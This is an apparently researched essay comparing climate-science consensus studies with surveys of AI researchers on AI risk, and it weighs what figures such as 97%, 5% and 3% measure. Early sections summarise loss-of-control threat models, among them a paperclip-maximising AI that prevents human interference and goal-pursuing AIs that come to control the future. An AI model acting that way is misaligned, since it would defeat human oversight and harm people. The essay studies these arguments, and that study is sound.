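# Climate Science Consensus as a Model for Establishing the Legitimacy of AI Risk

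## Why people worried about AI risk looked to climate science

"AI risk" loosely refers to the harms that artificial intelligence might cause, from scams and lost jobs to human extinction. Climate change is the best-known case in which agreement among scientists led much of the world to take a danger seriously. Since at least the late 2010s, some people worried about AI have proposed getting their concerns taken seriously in the same way, by bringing experts to agreement and then publicizing it. The plan appealed to them in large part because their gravest claims once received little respect.

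### What the term covers

Some of these harms don't require more advanced AI. People already use AI for fraud and disinformation, and disputes over copyright, privacy and jobs are under way. In late 2025, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in the newsletter Transformer, found little cohesion among those who object to AI, who include Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, neighbourhoods protesting against a data centre, and researchers writing about the singularity (a hypothetical point at which machine progress outruns human understanding). Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became a major funder of work on AI risk, describes the dangers more abstractly. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sorts them into misuse, accidents and harmful effects on society, and says they could plausibly grow into global catastrophes.

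Loss of control is the gravest worry. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets out the reasoning. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, without working out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. They will still make the systems highly competent, and that competence will bring power. AIs will then control most of what happens in the future, and the outcomes will be bad for people.

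Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An AI system could do this without hating anyone. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example of a very intelligent system whose job is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that it could make more by turning the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory. It also has a reason to stop anyone who tries to interfere, since interference would mean fewer paperclips.

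For decades the people who discussed such outcomes were guessing, and the more careful ones admitted it. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". By 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was warning of human extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees, who had written a whole book about threats to civilisation, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and likened belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues think that Rees was being perfectly reasonable, because nobody at that point had either a formal framework or observations to support claims on that scale. (Rees went on to co-edit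 the book in which their history appears.)

AI researchers had their own reasons to distance themselves from concerns about AI risk. Their field had promised too much before, and each disappointment had led to an "AI winter", a period of years in which funding and interest dried up. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute suggests that some researchers dismissed talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than humans in all major respects, partly to protect the field's reputation and funding. He adds that most people think of technology as a tool, so a machine that turns on its makers seems to them like something from a film. Journalists reinforced this impression by often illustrating their articles with pictures of the Terminator. Baum acknowledges that he is inferring motives from what people wrote, and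 many sceptics, such as the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars, simply thought that human-level AI was too far away to matter.

### Respectability first

The early advocates responded by trying to recruit people whom nobody could call cranks. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, recalled that around 2007 the usual objection was that only "random Internet crackpots" believed in AI risk. After Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk declared their concern, the objection became that no real expert in AI shared it. So Alexander drew up a list of real experts. Each had to be either a full professor at a good university with highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist in industry, and had to have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme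 risk. The list included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning.

The list refuted the claim that no serious researcher was worried, but it could not show how common the worry was, because Alexander had chosen people who were worried. He himself feared that readers would see "dueling lists of luminaries". One commenter, sceptical of the whole subject, remarked that people who are optimistic about a possibility are the most likely to study it. Another thought the position of AI researchers was "more or less equivalent to the case of global warming in climatology".

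Credentials also had to come from the right field. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that Russell began speaking out in 2013, which he thinks ought to have settled whether serious people were concerned. But Krueger's colleagues worked on deep learning, the method behind the current boom, and they dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI". Krueger dates the change to 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out and a leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop on the subject. He says that together these brought the problem "some legitimacy". His conversations with other researchers became more polite, but not much deeper. They would hear that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, say that this was cool, and go on to describe their work on computer vision. This is one person's recollection, but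 it suggests that a topic can become respectable some time before many people believe in it.

From the start, people worried about AI risk had to work out how to present it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, was the best-known group working on the topic. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) published in summary, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt advised MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, to talk about badly engineered systems and unacceptable software errors. Steinhardt reasoned that more and more things would depend on autonomous software, and that any engineer could see the point of making it reliable. Muehlhauser replied that he had already drafted a piece along those lines, but that some people were not excited about the framing.

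Funders looked for the same sort of approval. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that GiveWell already knew the arguments and spent its early effort finding out why mainstream computer scientists had so little to say about them. It paused that inquiry when it heard of a conference on the subject, which it then attended. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, held the conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It brought together leading AI builders from universities and companies with economists, lawyers and ethicists, and it produced an open letter. The institute's own account, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), explains that it admitted no journalists and let nobody repeat a speaker's words without permission, so that people would be candid. That December, Conn (2015) wrote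 in *The AI Wars*, on the institute's website, that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of the year and that "that all changed quickly", which is the organisers' verdict on their own work. The next year Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* that Open Philanthropy would make the cause a major priority.

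Advocates did not go straight to the public partly because they doubted the public would follow the argument. "Pamphlets work for wells in Africa," one participant wrote in *MIRI strategy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong from around 2013, but the ideas behind MIRI's mission were too many steps from anything a reader already believed. Someone asked whether that same person had not been converted by a single short paragraph of I. J. Good. Another participant, who worked on general-purpose AI, argued that MIRI should worry less about the opinions of laypeople than about the researchers who might build a dangerous system, who were listening and remained unconvinced. In 2018, Baum similarly discussed the groups developing the technology first among the audiences that mattered and the lay public last, and said that the public's importance was not well established.

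The field also lacked people to make its case to the public. After ChatGPT got the public talking about AI, a long-time reader of LessWrong asked, in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), why nobody had spent the previous decade preparing to address the wider world. Someone replied that the field had been tiny. A few of its members were already writing for the public or working on policy, and the purely technical researchers who might have joined them were mostly "computer science nerds with no particular talent at talking to people". The same person added that nobody had known which policies to ask for, and that voters cared far more about the economy and health care. A man who had been running volunteer outreach projects said more bluntly that the movement's thinkers had sometimes actively discouraged attempts to reach a broad audience. These explanations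 were given after the event by people with a stake in them, but they fit what the same circles were writing in 2013.

Advocates were also afraid of publicity. They feared that if journalists excited the public about killer machines that never appeared, AI research would suffer another AI winter and researchers would blame them. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, wrote that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Alexander thought that researchers were weighing the need to start some preliminary work against the danger of a "giant backlash", and stressed that the leaders of the movement wanted no ban on AI research. Baum warned that attacking the people who might build superintelligence could make them less willing to listen about safety. Another fear was that AI risk would become a partisan issue. An organiser at PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt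 to the most advanced AI development, told Transformer that climate had become polarised in the United States and that AI must avoid the same fate "at all costs".

Not everyone kept to the quiet approach. By 2024 MIRI wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in politics without seeming absurd. By then the risks had become easier to mention. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had once played them down, wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that people no longer systematically ridiculed the risks but still did not take them seriously enough.

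### The climate example

Advocates had recruited eminent individuals, but the other side had some too. Unlike climate scientists, advocates had no way to show where the field as a whole stood. Climate change became a more prominent comparison after 2013, when the LessWrong post *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* listed it as just one of ten possibilities, along with nuclear weapons and the Spanish flu.

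People who compare AI risk with climate change often cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the 97% consensus figure. The IPCC is a United Nations body that has assessed climate research since 1988. It does no research of its own. Scientists review published work and report to governments, which approve the summaries. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a similar body for AI in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). The 97% is the usual figure for the share of climate scientists who accept that human activity is causing the present warming, and it comes from surveys of scientists and counts of published papers.

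Research on how science informs policy distinguishes credibility from legitimacy, and a body like the IPCC has to earn both. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied cases that included water management in the United States, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They define credibility as whether a person perceives information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimacy as whether a person perceives the process that produced it as unbiased and fair, with proper regard for the values and concerns of the different parties. They add salience, which is relevance to a decision that somebody faces. Their 2003 article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, concludes that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they strengthen all three together.

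Credibility and legitimacy are perceptions, so the same report can be credible in Washington and not among farmers in Zimbabwe. Few people can check the science themselves, and most judge its credibility by proxies such as who took part, which organisation ran the work, and whether "interests" seem to have decided the result. Alexander's list was a proxy of that kind. Legitimacy has to be earned separately, and the IPCC nearly failed to earn it. Its founders concentrated on peer review and vetting participants, and delegates from developing countries began to ask why so few of their own scientists were involved. Gaining legitimacy can also reduce credibility because, as Cash and colleagues point out, including more parties makes a process fairer but can make the science look tainted by politics. In arguments about AI, legitimacy also has its everyday sense, meaning that a subject deserves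 a hearing.

### The argument from climate

Baum drew the parallel with climate science in print in 2018, when he recommended building "expert consensus and the perception thereof" to counter false beliefs about superintelligence. He declined to say which side of the open debates was right. Because there was "rather little consensus", he wrote, the first step was to work towards some through research articles, symposia and private correspondence. It had to rest on the best available analysis and not be "consensus for the sake of consensus". The next step was publicity, for which he drew on studies in which messages about scientific agreement had raised belief in climate science and support for cutting emissions. He also wrote that "the global warming literature provides good models for documenting expert consensus".

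Eight years later Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, returned to the comparison on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She compares science to a court, which throws out informative evidence because of its strict rules about what counts. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, and she reckons that something like a scientific consensus took about eighty more years. But the rules also let people with very different starting assumptions agree on a body of facts, and she would not want governments to give that up. She expects the evidence on AI risk to fall well short of the evidence that greenhouse gases warm the climate or that tobacco causes lung cancer, but she writes, "I think we do have a shot at building a real-life scientific consensus". She hopes it can arrive in time to justify serious technical standards,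 because the rapid progress of AI keeps giving researchers new things to test.

Neither writer lays the reasoning out in full. Put together, with the steps they take for granted filled in, the argument from climate is this:

1. The relevant experts agree on a claim that matters for policy.
2. Their agreement is good evidence for the claim.
3. A procedure that outsiders trust can show the agreement.
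4. Showing it changes what the public believes and what governments do.

Conclusion: AI risk can gain legitimacy in this way, as climate change did.

The claim in premise 1 could be any of many, since "AI risk" covers both copyright and extinction, and researchers might agree about one and disagree deeply about the other. The claim has to stay the same throughout the argument, because agreement that AI systems make errors is no evidence that they will escape human control. Premise 4 combines two effects that can occur separately, since voters may change their minds while ministers do nothing, or ministers may act without a change in public opinion. The conclusion is only about whether AI risk gets a hearing as a serious subject, so a person could accept it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

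## How agreement among climate scientists was measured

The first premise of the argument from climate is that the experts agree. Climate researchers have measured their agreement many times, and the studies behind the familiar 97% figure addressed different questions and covered different groups. Much of this work began in response to public claims that there was no agreement.

### Why anyone counted

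In 1991 the Western Fuels Association, which supplied coal to American power companies, spent $510,000 on a campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". It used dissenting scientists as spokesmen to make the science look unsettled. Reporters made this easier by habitually giving both sides equal space. Opponents of climate policy also collected signatures, most famously in the Oregon Petition. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a psychology paper on such tactics, describes an earlier case, the Leipzig Declaration of 1995. Many of its 105 signatories worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied signing it.

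In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republican politicians to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty, because he expected voters to change their views on global warming once they thought the science was settled. The next year Christine Whitman, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, said there had been less consensus on climate change as one of the agency's reports went through review.

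Whether scientists agree is a factual question that researchers could check. John Cook, who led the best-known count, explained his reasons in Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* in 2014. He said that people who think scientists agree about the cause of warming believe something must be done, while those who think scientists disagree see no harm in waiting. So Cook had a practical purpose for the count, as his critics often pointed out.

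### Reading papers and asking scientists

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, published an influential early count in 2004. The main American scientific societies had already issued statements agreeing with the IPCC that human activity was changing the climate. Oreskes thought these statements probably reflected their members' views but might have played down dissent, so she examined 928 abstracts published in peer-reviewed journals between 1993 and 2003. She counted three quarters of them as accepting the consensus, either explicitly or by implication because they studied the impacts of climate change or proposed ways to limit it. The remaining quarter dealt with research methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none of the 928 disagreed with the consensus.

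*Science* first printed Oreskes's search phrase as "climate change", then corrected it to "global climate change" in *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005). The shorter phrase returns several times as many papers, so her sample was narrower than the original wording implied.

In a study published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take an online survey, and 3,146 did. One question was whether human activity is "a significant contributing factor" in changing mean global temperatures, and 82% said yes. They then narrowed the group to those who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. Of the 77 specialists who answered the question, 75 (97.4%) said yes. If those 77 had been a random sample of such specialists, the true share could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. Among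 economic geologists, who study deposits worth mining or drilling, 47% said yes.

Like climate skeptics before them, William Anderegg and his colleagues used signatures as evidence. In 2010 they compiled a list of 1,372 researchers who had signed public statements about climate change, and sorted them by whether they accepted the IPCC's conclusion that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. About two thirds did. They then removed researchers with fewer than 20 climate publications, which according to Scientific American excluded roughly 80% of those unconvinced by the conclusion. Of the 200 researchers with the most publications, 2.5% were unconvinced.

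Anderegg, Prall and colleagues defended filtering for expertise by comparing it to medicine. A patient choosing a cancer treatment wants to know what 97% of oncologists think, and cares much less about the opinion of a vocal cardiologist. That is a good reason to filter, but ranking researchers by number of papers also favours those with long careers and large laboratories, and people who sign public statements may not be typical of their field.

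The wording of the question also affects the result. In a 2013 survey of the American Meteorological Society, 78% of the 124 members who specialised in climate said that the warming of the past 150 years was mostly human-caused. Another 10% said humans and nature had contributed equally, and 6% said that not enough was known to tell. When the researchers asked this last group in a follow-up whether humans had contributed at all, nearly all of them said yes, which brought the share who thought that humans had contributed to 93%.

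Cook, Oreskes and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus on consensus*, reviewed these results and concluded that 90% to 100% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing recent warming. The six studies behind that range were all by co-authors of the review. Their table also lists surveys by other people, several of which found less agreement. Gallup found 67% among 97 active researchers in 1991, and two German researchers found 40% in 1996 and 53% in 2003. Cook and his co-authors attribute the low German figures to loose sampling and a question that did not specify a time period. This explanation is plausible. When the survey was repeated in 2008, 36% of participants took "climate change" to mean any change at any time for any reason. That year's survey, which had a better sample and a more specific question, found 83.5% agreement. Agreement probably also grew as the evidence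 accumulated.

The sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman measured agreement from citations, without surveying scientists or having anyone interpret abstracts. They analysed the citations among 9,432 climate papers to see how far the papers fell into separate clusters whose papers mostly cited each other. A divided field tends to have such clusters, which fade as its members come to agree. Shwed and Bearman found that a consensus formed in the early 1990s. Their method doesn't give a percentage of agreement, but its results can't be affected by a rater's sympathies.

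Doran and colleagues repeated his 2009 survey in 2019, sending 10,929 invitations and receiving 2,780 replies (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021, *Consensus revisited*). This time they asked a stricter question, whether the Earth is getting warmer *mostly* because of human activity. Among 153 people whose climate expertise the team had confirmed independently, all but two (98.7%) said yes. Everyone who had published 20 or more climate papers in the previous five years agreed. Across all the Earth scientists who answered the question, the share was 91.1%, according to *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, a statement from LSU, where Myers and Doran worked. Agreement among economic geologists rose from 47% in the earlier survey to 84%. Three quarters of those invited never replied, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer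 a survey on it, but the change in wording probably doesn't explain the rise, because the new question was stricter.

### What the 97% is a percentage of

The most famous 97% figure comes from *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013). Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against climate science, searched for articles published from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and kept 11,944 abstracts. Two volunteers independently rated each abstract, seeing only its title and text. Their seven-level scale ran from stating that humans are the main cause of recent warming to putting the human share below half. The two raters disagreed about a third of the time. Disagreement fell to 16% after they could compare notes and change their ratings, and a third person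 settled the rest.

The volunteers judged that 3,896 abstracts endorsed human-caused warming and 78 rejected it. After re-reading a sample of 1,000 abstracts that had seemed to take no position, the team estimated that another 40 called the cause uncertain. The other 7,930, about two thirds of the total, took no position. The percentage that "agreed" depends on how one counts these.

| How one treats the abstracts | Sum | Share agreeing |
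|---|---|---|
| Leave out those with no position | 3,896 of 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Leave out the uncertain ones too | 3,896 of 3,974 | 98.0% |
| Count every abstract, and only endorsement as agreement | 3,896 of 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Count every abstract, and everything except rejection as agreement | 11,866 of 11,944 | 99.3% |

The 32.6% figure treats papers that take no position as if they expressed doubt, which they seldom do. Scientists write about open questions and rarely restate what their field already accepts. The geologist James Powell showed that counting this way would lead one to conclude that geologists reject plate tectonics, since nearly all current papers in that field take no position on it.

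Cook's team also had direct evidence about the abstracts that stated no position. They asked 8,547 authors to rate their own papers, this time on the full text. The 1,200 who replied supplied usable ratings for 2,142 papers and classed 62.7% of these as endorsing human-caused warming. The volunteers, working from the abstracts, had classed 36.9% of the same papers that way. The authors also rated 39 papers as rejecting human-caused warming, where the volunteers had found 12, so the abstracts had left out some dissent as well as much agreement. Of the papers that their authors rated as taking a position, 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming.

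The team also re-rated Oreskes's papers, or as close to the same set as they could get. Under their stricter rules, 28% of 894 abstracts endorsed the consensus, compared with 75% in her count. When authors rated 71 of these papers themselves, the figure was 69%. Neither Oreskes nor the volunteers found any rejections, and that part of her result does not depend on the choice of denominator.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, prefer to include papers that take no position. They found 88,125 papers from 2012 to 2020 and rated a random 3,000. After they removed 282 that were not climate science, four of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical, so 99.85% were not. When they left out the papers with no position, as Cook's team had, they got 99.53%. They also wrote software to pick out the 1,000 of the 88,125 papers whose wording most resembled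 that of known sceptical papers, based on words such as "cosmic" and "rays", and found 28 sceptical ones among them. The narrower search terms used in 2013 would not have found most of these sceptical papers, so that search had probably missed some dissent too.

Lynas and his co-authors count silence as agreement because, they argue, people who doubted human-caused warming would hardly publish study after study of its impacts without raising the question. This is persuasive for the 915 silent abstracts about impacts, but much weaker for the 790 about methods, since someone measuring polar ice by radar would leave out the cause of warming whatever they believed. A field in which nobody had considered the question would also score nearly 100% by this measure. They also argue, correctly, that their definition needs fewer subjective judgements, but Lynas did all the rating himself, whereas the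 earlier team used two raters for each abstract.

The 97% figure is the most defensible of these if it is quoted as a share of the abstracts that took a position, not of all climate papers. The claim that 97% of climate scientists agree is roughly right, but the surveys are better evidence for it than the abstracts.

### Tol's objections

The economist Richard Tol repeatedly criticised Cook's study. Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, re-analysed the ratings and found a slightly lower consensus. Cook's team replied in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014) that a basic calculation error had created about 300 rejections that did not exist, when the volunteers had found only 78. Even with all 300 included, the consensus would be about 90%, and Tol himself had written that the literature overwhelmingly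 supports human causation.

His *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) criticizes the rating procedure. Cook's team had not tested whether some raters leaned systematically one way, and had not explained how they kept the raters independent of each other or stopped earlier results from influencing later ones. These were reasonable criticisms because the raters were volunteers from a campaigning website who, as the team acknowledged, already accepted the consensus. The best reply is that scientists outside the project rated their own papers and produced almost the same percentage, but this reply is incomplete because only 14% of those asked responded.

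Tol also collected consensus figures from other people's studies and reported a range from 7% to 100%. Cook and colleagues traced the 7% to a subgroup that earlier researchers had picked out because its members were unconvinced, so the figure doesn't measure agreement across the field.

### What the scientists agreed on

The volunteers used a broad definition of "endorsement" that included abstracts that stated or merely assumed that greenhouse gases contribute to climate change. An abstract that mentioned a human contribution without giving a figure counted as an endorsement, but one that put the human share at 40% would have counted as a rejection. Few authors gave a figure. In the later sample, for which Lynas used the same scale, only 19 of the 849 abstracts that took a position explicitly called humans the primary cause.

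The 97% from the abstracts therefore supports the claim that humans are causing global warming. The evidence for the stronger claim, that humans have caused most of it, comes from surveys on that exact question, such as the one by Myers and her colleagues. In a 2012 survey that made a special effort to include known critics, about 90% of scientists with more than ten climate papers agreed.

None of these studies measured agreement about how bad the warming will be, how much damage a given amount of it would do, or whether to tax carbon or build nuclear plants. In 2013 the IPCC declined to give a best estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, because different lines of evidence gave different values. Seven years later a group of climate scientists combined those lines and estimated a two-in-three chance that it lies between 2.6 and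 3.9 °C. A person could favor either end of that range, or a value well outside it, and still belong to the 97%. A 2013 post on Barack Obama's Twitter account nonetheless said that 97% of scientists agreed climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous", although nobody had asked them whether it was dangerous.

Climate researchers agreed on the cause of warming that thermometers had already recorded. Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask for forecasts, so even strong agreement in them would be of a different kind.

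### Whether counting was worth doing

In *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (2017), Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues accept that humans are warming the climate but think that counting agreement among scientists was largely a distraction. The count was meant to end an argument, but it started another about coding rules, which went on in blogs and journals and reached the US Congress. They think this was predictable, since each side of a contested and expensive question has reason to pick apart the other's methods. They also object that scientists agree mainly on a minimal claim, while people mostly argue about what to do, which depends on values as well as facts. Calling the science settled can become a way of avoiding that debate.

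Pearce and his co-authors also doubt that governments wait for scientists to agree. Before the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted ozone-destroying chemicals, hopes for an ambitious agreement were low despite talk of a scientific consensus. They credit the change in prospects to the unexpected discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and a U-turn by the big chemical companies. Rick Perry, as governor of Texas, presided over the largest wind-power industry of any American state even though he rejected the climate consensus.

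Cook and Oreskes each replied, agreeing that climate policy needs more than public belief in a consensus. But Oreskes pointed out that opponents still used "no consensus" as a talking point, and Cook warned of the dangers of leaving it unanswered. Both cited fossil fuel companies' market research, which had found that scientific uncertainty was useful for fighting regulation. In *A Reply to Cook and Oreskes on Climate Science Consensus Messaging* (2017), the critics, Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues, found it odd that scholars should treat corporate research as proof of how knowledge affects decisions.

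The critics also had survey figures from that year showing that only 13% of Americans knew that more than 90% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Yet 58% thought that humans were the main cause, and 69% of registered voters wanted the United States in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming. These figures are good evidence that people can support climate policy without knowing how many scientists agree, but they cannot show whether more people would support it if they did know. Finding that out requires telling people the number and measuring whether their support changes.

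## What AI researchers agree and disagree about

AI risk has no counterpart to climate science's 97% consensus figure. Survey teams have asked different groups of AI researchers different questions, and the two best-known results appear to contradict each other. In one survey, half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. In the other, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest concern. The first result produced headlines about AI wiping out humanity, and the team behind the second offered its result as a corrective.

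### The survey behind the 5%

AI Impacts, which set out the ten arguments for existential risk, began polling AI researchers in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey of people who had published in the past year at six leading AI venues. About 20,000 researchers were invited, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and 2,778, or roughly one in seven, took part.

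The team gave most questions to random subsets of these people, and asked 1,321 of them what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for the audience of a Harvard event. The mean is much higher because some people gave very large numbers. Grace and colleagues also asked other versions of the question. Depending on the version, 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

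About 68% of these researchers thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

AI researchers' forecasts of when machines would match people depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The answer format also affected the forecasts. On the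 task question, respondents who were asked for the chance by certain years implied an even chance after 34 years, while those who were asked for the year when the chance would reach certain levels implied 17 years.

The figure for extinction may be just as fragile. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey about the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People who have never thought hard about an unlikely event will often give a small round number when asked for a percentage.

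Some AI researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also said that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who support the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that there should be at least one survey of whether researchers think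 existential risk is a concern, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments.

Dietterich's complaint about assumptions is fair for the questions that contain them, but the question that produced the 5% does not assume that human-level AI will arrive. His refusal points to a bigger problem, because if people who dislike a survey's premise don't take part, the respondents will be more sympathetic to it than the field is. Selection may also bias results the other way in some respects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

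Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey's list of venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace and colleagues had expanded from two venues to six in 2023 and found that this made no notable difference to opinion, but all six are technical, so the comparison does not address Mitchell's objection. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and wrote that the results were coming soon in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the method against what she regards as misunderstandings.

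### The survey behind the 3%

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They work in science and technology studies at University College London, and they think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied and unsure their opinions are. In summer 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server between 2020 and early 2024, and they published their report in March 2026.

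The survey's reported response rate is 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of the people invited. Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in as many as three. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4%, or roughly 126 people, named existential risk.

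The size of each category depends on how the coders defined it. They counted "alignment and control", meaning worries about whether AI will stay in line with human values and under human control, separately at 4.0%, and human disempowerment at 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 8.4% of answers, close to the share for misinformation. Karanam, the main coder, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. But if these categories are merged, related categories of other worries should be merged too, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of bad, careless or excessive use of AI. Existential risk was not the leading worry under any of these groupings.

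The low response rate matters more than the sample size, because a large group of volunteers can be as unrepresentative as a small one. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who like answering such questions probably differ from those who don't. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, although companies increasingly dominate AI research. The survey was available only in English, and its sample included scientists who merely apply AI and social scientists who study it. The answers date from mid-2024, and AI has changed a great deal since.

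### Why both can be right

The 5% is the median probability of extinction that researchers gave AI Impacts, while the 3% is the share of people who told the London team that extinction was their greatest worry. A researcher could think that AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and is certain to fill elections with fake videos. She would answer 5% to AI Impacts, but she might well tell the London team that misinformation worried her most, because she already sees it every day. If every AI researcher thought as she does, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and the London team would find nobody whose greatest worry was extinction.

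More than half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey also thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about each of six scenarios, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. The researchers who worry about extinction and those who worry about false information are not two separate groups.

The imaginary researcher is less clearly consistent. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, and someone who believed that number would seem to have a strong reason to put the risk first. She may worry more about risks that are near or that she can do something about. Or she may not really believe her 5%, which would fit Dietterich's suspicion that few respondents do a careful risk analysis before they answer.

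Both results therefore support weaker conclusions than people often draw from them. The median of 5% shows that researchers do not rule out catastrophe, but it is weak evidence that they are alarmed. The 3% shows that extinction is rarely their main concern, though they may still take it seriously.

### Who counts as an expert

Agreement rose when climate researchers narrowed their samples to people who published on climate, and hardly anyone disputed that these were the right people to ask. AI risk has no such obvious specialists. Someone who designs neural networks knows how they work but may know little about forecasting or how institutions respond to new technology. Grace and colleagues describe their own respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

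People who work on existential risk disagree widely about how likely it is. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave estimates from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

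People who think the danger is small rarely make a career of preventing it, and the organisers acknowledged that the group was self-selected. Climate scientists are also self-selected to some extent, but a student can take up climate science out of an interest in clouds, whereas people attend a summit on existential security because that subject interests them. The audience at the Harvard event answered nearly the same question as AI Impacts' respondents, and its average estimate was three times theirs even before the event, which shows how strong the effect of self-selection can be.

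| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
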